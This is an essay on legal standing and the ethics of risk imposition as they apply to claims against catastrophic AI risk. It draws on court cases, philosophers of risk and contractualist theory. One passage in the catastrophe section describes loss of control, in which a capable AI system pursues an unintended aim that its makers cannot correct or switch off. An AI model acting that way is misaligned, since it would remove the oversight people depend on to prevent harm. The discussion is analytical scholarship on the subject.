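# Who can claim rights protection against catastrophic risk from advanced AI

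## What a rights claim requires and how a threat can be diffuse

Human rights law allows people to complain to a court when a state breaches their rights, and in some cases when it fails to protect those rights from a danger that others create. Judges usually ask first whether the danger is real, and whether it falls on the person complaining or on some definite group. People who live near a factory that leaks gas can show both. A catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would not be confined to a definite group. Researchers and company executives have described it as a threat to humanity as a whole, as did the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in a September 2026 speech that CNA covered in *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. It is unclear who could bring a claim about such a threat.

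In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, asked a federal court to bar OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from offering its products in the state until the company could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt pointed out that industry leaders had acknowledged existential risks. That September the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Hunt had listed things that "could" or "may" happen to the islands' jobs, tourism and language, and the judge found these too speculative. Separately, the judge found that Hunt had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. His expertise made no difference, because knowing about a danger does not give a person a stake in it. Hunt amended the complaint,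 and in October the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

Hunt sued a company, and the judge weighed economic, cultural and social harms. Suppose instead that a resident sues the state to make it restrain AI development, arguing that AI may otherwise kill everyone, including the resident. That harm is about as grave as a harm can be, but because it threatens everyone, the judge can still ask why this resident in particular should be able to bring the claim.

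### The parts of a claim

A claim-right is a right held by one party that corresponds to a duty another party, the duty-bearer, owes them. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out this pairing in 1913. In a loan, for example, the lender's right to repayment and the borrower's duty to repay are the same relation described from each side. But governments ought to do many things that no one has a claim-right to. It might be wise to fund a space telescope even though no citizen has a right to one. So the resident has to establish more than that restraining AI would be good policy.

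The right must also impose a positive obligation, meaning a duty on the state to act to protect people, as distinct from its duty not to harm them. This is because the complaint in the example is that the state does nothing while companies build the dangerous system. Such duties are well established in Europe. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights traced them through earlier cases on dangerous industries and natural disasters. They arise in those cases once there is a threat to the right to life, subject to tests of how real and how close the danger is.

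A rights claim fails if it names the wrong duty-bearer, as one of Hunt's five claims did. Hawaii's constitution obliges the state and its subdivisions to conserve natural resources for the public, and Hunt tried to hold OpenAI to that obligation. The judge permanently dismissed the claim because the obligation does not apply to private companies, but allowed Hunt to rewrite the other four, which concerned public nuisance and defective products.

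Those four had failed for lack of standing, the legal entitlement to bring a particular claim before a particular court. In United States federal courts, a plaintiff must show an actual or likely injury that the defendant's conduct causes and that a ruling would probably remedy. Hunt also had trouble with the remedy requirement, because an order against OpenAI alone would have left comparable systems from other companies running in Hawaii. A resident who sued the government would face a further difficulty, because the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that standing is usually much harder to establish when the complaint is about the government's failure to regulate someone else. The injury then depends on that third party's future conduct, which the plaintiff must show is predictable.

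### Owing a duty and being able to enforce it

Whether the state owes a person a duty and whether that person may enforce it in a particular court are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A court that answers "no" to the second has not thereby answered "no" to the first, but its ruling is easily reported that way ("court rejects claim that AI endangers residents").

In the Supreme Court case, several doctors and medical associations challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions in 2016 and 2021 to loosen its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. A federal appeals court thought the agency had probably acted unlawfully both times. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed without deciding whether the agency had broken the law, because the plaintiffs neither prescribed nor used the drug and so lacked standing. On this view, an agency can break the law without anyone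 being able to challenge it in federal court. The Court said that the possible absence of anyone else who could sue is no reason to find standing, and that the political process may have to settle some issues.

An agency's duty to follow its own statute may be owed to nobody in particular, so perhaps no claim-right went unheard in that case. It is harder to say this of the European climate case, in which an association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The European Court of Human Rights said that states should act to secure the rights of people whom climate change affects now, and of people within their jurisdiction whom it may severely affect later. Those duties are owed to people, yet the court turned the four women away and let the association proceed. Sefkow-Werner's *Consistent Inconsistencies in the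 ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* describes the result as a high threshold for individuals and mostly formal criteria for the association, which did not have to show that the people it represented would have met the individual threshold. The association could therefore seek to enforce a duty owed to other people.

Conversely, a party can be entitled to a hearing without having a valid claim. For example, American courts recognise the injury of a manufacturer that loses sales when a regulator approves a rival product. They will hear its case, but it will lose if the regulator acted lawfully.

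### What the catastrophe would be

A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or ruin on the scale of whole societies. One kind is existential risk, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines as the potential for extinction or for an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several routes to catastrophe, two of which matter most for rights claims. One is large-scale misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to, for example, design a pathogen they could not have designed unaided. The other is loss of control, in which a highly capable system pursues an aim its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it or switch it off. The paper also discusses competition between developers and accidents inside organisations, which can make misuse or loss of control more likely.

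Most writing on AI catastrophe describes a sudden event. Kasirzadeh argues that catastrophe could also build up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust in institutions, until a modest shock brings down a society too weakened to absorb it. The difference matters to claimants because a sudden event may have no victims until it harms everyone, whereas a gradual collapse would injure people along the way, such as someone who lost their savings to an automated fraud. That person could probably sue, but the claim would be about the fraud, and a court could compensate them in full without considering the collapse.

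### Three ways in which victims can be unspecified

Lawyers and philosophers call a risk diffuse when it is spread over a population with no one singled out. The word covers situations that have little in common.

Sometimes a danger will harm some people, but nobody can say which ones. In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Nobody could have named the victims the day before, though it was easy to describe the passengers as a group. Sometimes the victims can't be identified even afterward. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions told the European Court of Human Rights that human-induced climate change accounted for 31.3% of heat-related deaths in Switzerland between 1991 and 2018, but this figure does not show which deaths those were.

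A danger can also threaten everyone together. If a runaway AI system killed all of humanity, every person would be a victim, so it is clear in advance who the victims would be.

Some potential victims do not yet exist. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopian society as an existential catastrophe, and most of the people who would live under it have not been born. The Strasbourg court's reference to people affected "in the future" could cover only people already alive, such as a child who will be old in 2090, or it could also cover that child's grandchildren. Extinction raises a further difficulty because it would prevent later generations from existing at all, and it is disputed whether preventing people from existing can wrong them.

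One technology can create all of these situations. The victims of an engineered pandemic would be unknown in advance if it killed a tenth of the population, but known if it killed everybody.

### Doubt about the event

None of this is the same as doubt about whether the disaster will happen. Here is an invented comparison. A chemical plant in a city of one million people is certain to kill 100 residents over the next decade, and nobody can tell which 100. Another city of the same size lies under a dam that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting over the decade, and if it bursts everyone drowns. When an event has probability *p* and would kill *k* people out of *N*, chosen as if by lot, each person's risk is *p* × *k*/*N*:

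- For the plant, 1 × 100/1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.
- For the dam, 1/10,000 × 1,000,000/1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

Expected deaths are also the same, at 100, but the two cases differ in what is uncertain. People living near the plant know that there will be deaths, but not whether they will be among the dead. For people living under the dam, the uncertainty is whether the deaths will happen at all, since they know exactly who would die.

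Extinction by AI resembles the dam, except that people disagree about *p*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, as the Associated Press reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A researcher at the same company put the risk of extinction at 10%, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic among five firms sued over AI control claims*. The two figures are compatible because a future can go really badly and leave most people alive, which is also why a claimant cannot cite Amodei's number as their own risk of death. Both are personal judgments, and as Kasirzadeh notes, data for estimating unprecedented risks are scarce, whereas engineers assessing a dam can study other dams. Still, if the 10% figure were anywhere near right, each person alive would face a risk a thousand times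 that of the people under the dam, so disagreement about the number is a poor reason to treat the risk as zero.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In "Extinction is a risk", the word refers to the event, not its probability. A claimant who has shown only that such an event is conceivable has not yet answered the judge who called Hunt's harms speculative.

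### Identifiable, but not singled out

Identifiability means being able to say, before a harm occurs, which persons or which definite group face it. A threat to everyone alive easily meets this requirement because the group, though enormous, has a definite membership. The resident in the example can prove that they belong to it by showing that they are alive, so in this respect they are better placed than the people near the chemical plant.

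The resident lacks particularity, the requirement that a threat affect the claimant individually and, on some tests, more than the general public. These two versions can give opposite answers. The U.S. Supreme Court requires that an injury affect the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way", and borrows Justice Antonin Scalia's question "What's it to you?" "I would be dead" seems a complete answer, since a person's death is personal to them however many others die too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, applying the same rule, asked Hunt how he would fare differently from his neighbours. "I would be dead" does not answer that question, because his neighbours would be dead too.

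The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights submitted in the Swiss climate case that an applicant can be individually affected even when a large part of the population is too. Slovakia's government argued in the same case that the notion of a victim could not extend to every potentially vulnerable group. Requiring a claimant to stand out from the public would, oddly, let villagers sue over a leak that threatens only their village but let nobody sue over one that threatens the whole country. Defenders of the stricter test can reply that everyone has reason to vote against a danger everyone shares, and that courts should leave such dangers to elected governments. The US Supreme Court has said something similar, warning against a system in which 330 million citizens could sue whenever they believed the government was acting unlawfully. But the Court was describing concerned bystanders, a group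 that does not include people whom a catastrophe would kill.

Claimants have meanwhile looked for injuries that set them apart from the public. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a California state court to stop five AI companies from developing new models, arguing that the companies cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm. The Associated Press reported that the groups cited having to divert resources from other planned work as their own injury. That injury distinguishes them from the public, but they share the risk that led them to sue with everyone else.

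## When exposing someone to a risk wrongs them

A resident who sues over catastrophic risk from AI can argue that a catastrophe would kill them. They are still alive, though, and the project they object to may turn out well. The first question is therefore whether exposing them to the risk already wrongs them, and the second is which court would hear their claim.

Philosophers usually approach the question of whether exposing someone to a risk wrongs them through Russian roulette. Someone puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. Almost everyone agrees that the shooter acted wrongly, but they disagree about whether the shooter wronged the sleeper, that is, infringed one of the sleeper's rights. A person needs such a right to claim protection against being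 put at risk. If building dangerous AI infringes nobody's rights until it hurts somebody, then a project that kills everyone at once infringes no rights until it kills them, and by then nobody is left to make a claim.

### A right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the Risk Thesis, which holds that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He argues that this right would explain many things people already believe, such as that a researcher may expose a volunteer to radiation but not someone who refuses, that a bystander may use proportionate force to stop the roulette player, and that a government may punish the player afterwards. Rights are mostly about consent, defence and punishment, so it would be surprising if they had nothing to do with harms that are only probable. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right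 Against Risk Imposition*, adds that no amount of enjoyment could justify the game, which is another sign that a right is at stake.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, accepts that we have a right not to be harmed by others but rejects the thesis that we also have a right not to be put at risk of harm. She imagines a man who clears his land by throwing a log into the highway. A neighbour who walks there every morning sees the log in time. If the man infringed the neighbour's right, he might also have infringed the right of someone in Hong Kong who could have changed plans, flown in and tripped. Thomson would rather not say that he did. She also doubts that the risk had any definite size, because a fall could have meant a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. She thinks the roulette case is wrong because it imposes a high risk for no good reason, and she sees no need to mention a right.

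The Hong Kong objection is weak against a danger that would reach Hong Kong too. McCarthy can answer the point about size by multiplying each possible injury by its probability and adding up the results. Thomson's explanation of roulette is harder to answer. If she is right, the resident can say the developer acts wrongly, but not that it wrongs them. She also denies that anyone has a claim to rescue, which would make the resident's moral case against a state that stands by even weaker. Human rights law differs on this point because it places positive obligations on states.

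### What the sleeper lost

One way to defend the right is to argue that risk is itself a harm. Most people would rather be bruised for certain than face a small chance of death, so being at risk seems bad for you. Thomson rejects this argument because preferring a small harm to a risk does not make the risk a harm. Treating risk as a harm also leads to double counting. Suppose lightning strikes two hikers and injures them equally, though one was on an exposed ridge and the other in a fairly safe valley. If risk were a separate harm, the hiker on the ridge would be worse off overall, which is hard to believe. Other writers have said that risk harms people by frustrating their wish to be safe. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry replied that people can prefer almost anything, including danger.

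McCarthy's account does not depend on risk being a harm. He holds that the sleeper was "prospectively worse off", meaning in a worse position with regard to what might happen, and that the right protects people's prospects. Philosophers call a complaint about prospects an ex ante complaint. Bowen points out in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* that such a right fits poorly with the view that rights exist to protect their holders' wellbeing, because the sleeper's wellbeing is intact.

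John Oberdiek, whose *Imposing Risk* (2017) includes a chapter on a right against risking, holds that people exposed to a risk lose options. If I lay traps in a field, you can no longer safely walk there, even if you never try to and never learn about the traps. A 2013 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that risk "limits" options only metaphorically. The account also has difficulty with the sleeper, who was not about to go anywhere, and with babies, since playing roulette on a baby is wrong although a baby has no plans to disrupt. It is hard to apply to AI as well, because people can walk around a trapped field, but a threat to everyone leaves them no safe alternative. Either the developer has removed every safe option or, since people go on living much as before, hardly any.

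Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, connect the wrong to domination, which is one party's unchecked power over another. The wrong may also lie in disrespect. Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, mentions a view on which I wrong you by failing to treat you as someone to whom I owe a justification. Either idea explains how the sleeper can complain without having suffered a loss, and either would let the resident object without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. A company that can risk everyone's life and answers to nobody dominates people whether the odds of catastrophe are 1% or 0.1%. But both complaints then depend more on accountability than on danger, so a developer could weaken them by publishing its reasons and letting a regulator halt its work, even if this made nobody safer.

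### The paralysis problem

A right against every risk seems to forbid ordinary activities. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, saw this as a serious problem for theories of natural rights. If every risk infringes a right, and infringing a right is always wrong, then nobody may drive. Smith's example is making toast, which carries perhaps a one-in-billions risk of a fire that kills the neighbour. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two responses. One is to set a threshold below which risks infringe no right. The other is to stop treating rights as absolute and require compensation from those who infringe them.

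Two cases help to test the answers. In the first, McCarthy imagines driving in the country every Sunday for pleasure, each time imposing a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. In the second, an AI developer runs a project that we assume, for illustration, has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The project is 10,000 times as dangerous to Jones as one drive, and the Sunday drives would have to continue for more than 190 years to impose the same total risk on him.

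### Drawing a line

Suppose people have a right only against risks of death of at least 1 in 100,000. The Sunday drive imposes a tenth of that risk and infringes no one's right, while the AI project imposes 1,000 times that risk and infringes everyone's. Both verdicts seem sensible, and thresholds are also attractive because lawyers are used to them.

Applying a threshold requires deciding what counts as one risk. Ten Sunday drives together reach the threshold of 1 in 100,000. If the driver may count each drive separately, the developer can split the project into 2,000 stages, each adding a risk of 1 in 200,000, and never reach it. Anyone who defends a threshold needs a rule that prevents this splitting without also requiring drivers to add up the risks of a lifetime of driving.

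McCarthy has a different objection, which is that the threshold above favours spreading danger thinly over many people. Someone who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical could dump it in a pond, exposing one neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or pour it into a river, exposing a million people to a 1 in a million risk each. Under the threshold, using the pond infringes a right and using the river does not. Yet if the million risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that pouring the chemical into the river kills somebody.

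This gap does not arise with the risk of human extinction from AI because each person bears the whole risk, as in the bursting dam case. A project that might kill one unknown person in every million is more like the river case, where a threshold could leave the victims with no complaint.

### Weighing risk against benefit

McCarthy's own solution is to keep the right against every risk but deny that rights are absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a drug from your cupboard to save my life. I may take it, but I then owe you for it. I have infringed your right permissibly. McCarthy takes from Thomson the idea that an infringement is permissible when its benefit sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. Some philosophers reserve the word "violation" for an infringement without sufficient justification.

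He measures the burden by multiplying harm by probability. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm, a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm and the certainty of a one-unit harm are equally burdensome. If death counts as *D*:

- One Sunday drive burdens Jones by *D*/1,000,000.
- The AI project burdens Jones, and everyone else, by *D*/100.

A little pleasure can outweigh the first. To keep the same ratio of benefit to burden, the project would have to do 10,000 times as much good for each person it endangers.

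A developer might argue that the project would improve many people's prospects despite a 1% risk of death. If advanced AI cured most diseases, it could raise their chances of surviving the next few decades by more than the risk would lower them. But the gains would be uneven. A dying patient might gladly accept the risk for the chance of a cure, while a healthy twenty-year-old would face the same risk with less to gain. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* objects more generally that utilitarian weighing always lets a large enough advantage to one person justify a disadvantage to another. McCarthy, by contrast, thinks that the good must probably be much greater than the burden, and that in normal circumstances no benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. His theory leaves it to intuition whether the same is true of a 1% chance of death.

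Smith objects that this trivializes rights, because a right has little force if wanting toast is enough to outweigh it. McCarthy anticipates this objection and suspects that people don't take small risks seriously enough.

Playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber revolver is exactly as risky as driving past him, and it might be just as enjoyable, yet only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that intention makes the difference, because the player means to endanger Jones and the driver merely foresees the danger. Smith is not persuaded. Suppose my toaster is broken, and someone offers to make me toast if I play this roulette on my neighbour. I only want toast, but what I do is hardly better than playing for its own sake. Conversely, if I make toast purely to create a tiny risk of burning my neighbour to death, I am a nasty person, but stopping me by force would be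 disproportionate. These examples seem to show decisively that intention is not the full explanation. Appealing to intention would not help the resident anyway, since developers do not intend to kill anyone.

Smith proposes a different measure of risk, based on whether the harm would need a special explanation. When a Russian roulette player kills someone, nobody needs one, however many chambers the gun had, because one of them had to hold the bullet. When a toaster fire kills a neighbour, people ask about the wiring, the smoke alarm and why nobody put the fire out. Smith therefore calls death a normal outcome of playing roulette and an abnormal outcome of making toast. He defends a right against actions that could harm us without much going abnormally wrong. Driving past Jones would not normally violate this right, since a fatal crash calls for an explanation such as failed brakes.

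On this view, the resident has to show how extinction would come about. If current methods tend to end in loss of control, the disaster would need no special explanation, and the project resembles roulette. If several independent safeguards would all have to fail, the project resembles the toaster fire and infringes no right of this kind, even at a 1% risk. Smith accepts a similar result for a river behind fences, where any victim would have to be a trespasser. That result is much harder to accept for a 1% chance that everyone dies. Smith does allow that people could also have a second right, against high probabilities of harm, and the AI case is a good reason to want both rights.

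### Compensation when nobody is left

Endörfer argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that compensation is likely to be an important part of a compromise between banning useful but dangerous activities and ignoring their risks. McCarthy describes two ways to arrange it. I could pay you as soon as I expose you to a risk, for example $10 for a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. Or I could promise to cover the loss if it happens and pay nothing otherwise. If you can count on the promise, it compensates you fully for the risk, because you are no worse off whether or not the loss happens.

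McCarthy usually prefers the promise, which he calls the Natural Lottery Rule. With a 1 in 10,000 risk, payments fall due 10,000 times less often than if people paid each time they imposed the risk. It is also easier to find a person who has been harmed than everyone who might have been, and nobody has to know the probability. Perry and Arthur Ripstein have argued that basing liability on risk does not fit negligence law, but *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends McCarthy against them.

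For drivers, the promise of compensation works well when the harm is a dented car or a broken leg. It works badly for death, because paying Jones's family does not compensate Jones. It fails completely for extinction, because Jones, the family, the developer and the courts would all be gone. Since the developer could never keep the promise, it is worth nothing now either, and everyone bears the entire risk without compensation.

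The remaining option is to pay people in advance. Suppose Jones would accept $10 for each Sunday drive. At the same rate, a 1% risk of death would cost $100,000. Paying that to 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. This figure assumes that people would accept the same price per unit of risk when the risk is 10,000 times larger, but many would refuse at any price. The developer would also need to agree with everyone on the probability, which the promise did not require.

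The project may still be permissible. For McCarthy, infringing the right creates a duty to compensate, but the infringement may be permissible if the good is great enough. But anyone who accepts dangerous activities such as driving only because someone will pay for the damage lacks that reason to accept the AI project. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Applied strictly to deaths, this principle would rule out the project however unlikely the deaths were, but it would also rule out the Sunday drive, because nobody can repair Jones's death. To permit driving, we would have to limit the principle to losses from which a whole society could not recover. That limit would be reasonable, but it would make the principle more about catastrophes than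 about what one individual owes another.

### Consent and fair exchange

A person who agrees to a risk has little ground to complain about it. But consent alone cannot solve the paralysis problem, because one neighbour who refused could stop everyone from driving. McCarthy requires consent only where the benefits do not already justify the risk, as with radiation. Where the benefits do justify it, he thinks people should still ask first unless asking would be too burdensome. It often would be, since drivers cannot tell whom they will pass, and many activities impose tiny risks on huge numbers of people.

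An AI developer cannot ask 8 billion people for consent. McCarthy's exception to the duty to ask covers only risks that the benefits already justify, so it avoids the perverse result that the duty weakens as the number of people in danger rises. If the benefits do not justify a 1% risk of death, the developer needs everyone's consent and will not get it. Governments might try to consent for their citizens, but no government can consent for people in other countries.

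A more promising defence of driving is that Jones drives too. The American legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that harm calls for compensation only when it comes from a risk greater than those the victim imposes in return. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Even if Jones has no car, Jones benefits from other people's driving by getting deliveries and being able to call an ambulance. Thomson's log example contains a similar idea. She writes that if the town had set aside a stretch of road for dumping debris, throwing a log there would not have been wrong, even though someone chose to walk there every day.

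Jones imposes no risk on the AI developer that is close to a 1% chance of death. Rival developers may endanger one another equally, but that doesn't make the risk to Jones reciprocal. So if fairness requires people to impose roughly equal risks on one another, the drive is permissible but the AI project is not. Hansson's version gives the developer more room to argue, because a system could work to Jones's advantage even if Jones imposes no risks. The developer would then have to show that the people who bear the danger also share fairly in the gains, and a promise of benefits to humanity in general does not show this.

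### When nobody can measure the probability

Insurers can count how often drivers kill people, but there is no such record for the 1%. Even for familiar risks, the size of the risk depends on whose information one uses. Suppose a driver's brakes have corroded where no mechanic would look. The drive is very dangerous given the state of the car, but safe given what anyone knew. Thomson describes a man who flips a light switch and, through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, sends a flash of electricity through the house next door, missing his neighbour. Thomson is willing to say that he imposed a high risk. By that standard, the AI project may be nearly harmless or nearly certain to kill us, depending on facts about the system that no one has discovered, so a claimant could not know whether they had a complaint.

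Oberdiek avoids this by tying the size of a risk to evidence. According to another review in Jotwell, he thinks people who impose risks must describe them in a way they could justify to others. They need not know everything, but they cannot rely on whatever they happen to believe. Under this standard, the most frightened critic would not get to decide how large the risk from AI is. A developer also could not call the danger negligible just because its engineers felt confident, especially when prominent people in the industry have publicly given high estimates of it.

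Disagreement about the size of the risk matters more for some complaints than for others. On McCarthy's method of weighing, cutting the estimate from 1% to 0.01% makes the burden a hundred times lighter and could change the verdict. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the verdict stays the same because both estimates exceed it. The resident's complaint can meet this threshold even if the 1% estimate is very unlikely to be correct. If a sceptic gives that estimate one chance in a thousand and otherwise takes the risk to be zero, the sceptic's own estimate is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is still enough. Someone who gives the 1% estimate only one chance in a million ends up a thousand times below the threshold, and the resident's disagreement with that person is about AI rather than rights.

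## Named victims, unknown victims and threats to everyone

The resident's 1% risk of death is the same size whether one person or 8 billion people face it. But people seem to react differently to a danger when they know whom it will hurt. In 1987 a small child named Jessica fell into a well in Texas, and strangers sent her family $700,000. Capping wells properly would also save children, but nobody can say which ones, and strangers probably wouldn't give that much money for it.

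The American economist Thomas Schelling gave names to this contrast in 1968. An identified life is that of a known person who needs help now, and a statistical life is that of someone the decision-maker cannot yet identify. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) quotes Schelling's example of a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Schelling expected many people to send small donations for her, but few to cry over a report that, without a sales tax, hospitals would decline and slightly more patients would die. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) links the preference for identified lives to a habit of funding treatment ahead of prevention.

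A court makes a similar distinction when it hears only people who can show that a danger threatens them or a definite group. If identified people have stronger moral complaints than unidentified ones, that could help justify the requirement.

### Experiments on helping

A victim with a name and a photograph also comes with details that might move a donor, so it is hard to test whether people care about identification alone. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) removed those details. In its laboratory study, participants were more willing to compensate people who lost money when the losers had already been chosen than when they were about to be chosen. In its field study, people gave more to a charity that had already chosen whom the money would help than to one that would choose later. The participants knew they would never learn anything personal about the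 people they were helping.

Later results are much weaker. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identification and helping. In 2024 Maier and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic on donations to identifiable and statistical victims. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. Its best estimate was that identification explained none of the variation in donations, with a margin of error up to 0.3%. Maier and colleagues did not repeat the 2003 studies, so the difference between "already chosen" and "about to be chosen" may be real. But there is now little reason to think that identifying victims generally has much effect on donations.

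Even a large effect would not show whether favouring identified victims is morally justified. Donors who do so could be making a mistake, or they could be responding to something that matters and that donors who treat everyone alike overlook. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, defends the preference but allows that people often hold it for bad reasons, such as faulty statistics or a tendency to favour the present over the future. To settle the question, we need a theory of what each person can complain about.

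### Complaints one at a time

Contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is such a theory. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. Disliking a principle is not enough to make rejecting it reasonable. Nor can a person reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

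Under contractualism, people may object only on their own behalf, so nobody can add many small complaints together to outweigh one large complaint (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contractualism*). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total wellbeing, would have to let Ann die if there were enough headaches. Contractualists would save her, because they compare her complaint with each headache sufferer's separately. Rights claims are similar in structure, because claimants complain about what happens to them, not about total wellbeing.

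The theory is simple to apply when we know what will happen to whom. When we don't, we can describe the people who might complain in two ways. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explains these by how we pick people out. Suppose a policy will kill one of Ann, Bob and Carl, and nobody knows which. If we pick them out by name, each has a one-in-three chance of dying, and an ex ante complaint about that chance. If we pick out "whoever dies", the description fits someone who is certain to die, although we don't know who. That person has an ex post complaint about death itself.

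### Three vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick defended the ex ante version in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), using two choices between vaccines that Rüger combines into one. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them all one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Each child's result is independent of the others.
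- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom we can already name because of a quirk in their genes.

We should expect about 1,000 deaths with Vaccine 2 as well. The chance that it works for every child is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is almost zero.

Ex ante and ex post contractualists both choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because a child who is sure to die has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg. They disagree about Vaccine 2. Ex post contractualists prefer Vaccine 1 to it, because some child will die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint outweighs any complaint about a leg. Ex ante contractualists prefer Vaccine 2, because each child can complain only of a 0.1% risk of death.

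Frick's main argument is to imagine choosing for one child alone. Rüger puts numbers on it, counting a life in full health as 10, death as 0 and life with a paralysed leg as 8. The expected values for Ann are then:

- Vaccine 1: 8
- Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so if we chose Vaccine 2, we could tell each of them, including those who die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. If we chose Vaccine 3, we could not say this to the 1,000 children it was never going to help.

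This is persuasive, but similar reasoning gives a strange result in a 1998 case from Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred workers are in a field with an unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them seriously. Only Z, who is not one of the workers, can disarm it, and Z will catch pneumonia by doing so. If pneumonia counts as 1 and the injury as 10, each worker has an ex ante complaint of 1/100 × 10, or 0.1. That is less than Z's complaint of 1, so Z may refuse to help, even though one worker will then suffer ten times what Z would have suffered. An ex post contractualist compares 10 with 1 and concludes that Z should disarm the mine.

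In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) argues that neither ex post nor ex ante contractualism can govern ordinary life. The ex post version forbids nearly everything, which is the paralysis problem again. Almost any useful project eventually harms someone, and anyone who dies because of a new bridge could reject it. Under the ex ante version, if everyone faces roughly the same risks and gains, each person will want the policy with the best expected result for themselves. That will usually be the policy with the best total, so contractualists reach the same answer as utilitarians by different reasoning. Scanlon began with the ex post version but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

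### Whether it matters that we know the names

Frick's theory treats Vaccine 3 as much worse than Vaccine 2, although about 1,000 children die with either. Rüger tests this by changing Vaccine 3. In the new version, doctors have identified the 1,000 children with the genetic quirk, but the computer system fails before they tell anyone, and the names are lost. The same children will still die. But as far as anyone knows, each of the million children now has a 0.1% risk of dying, so Frick's theory permits the vaccine. If a technician then recovered the names, the theory would forbid the vaccine.

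Rüger's other example is about a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at that box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the hostages. A disfigured hostage has a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, both versions of contractualism tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has these expected values:

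- If he shoots at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62
- If he shoots at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

So an ex ante contractualist must allow him to kill whoever is in the weak box, to spare 25 people a much smaller harm. The contractualist can reply that every hostage would have chosen this. Still, it is odd that a killing becomes permissible because nobody can see who is in the box. This theory would also give AI developers a reason not to find out whom their systems would harm.

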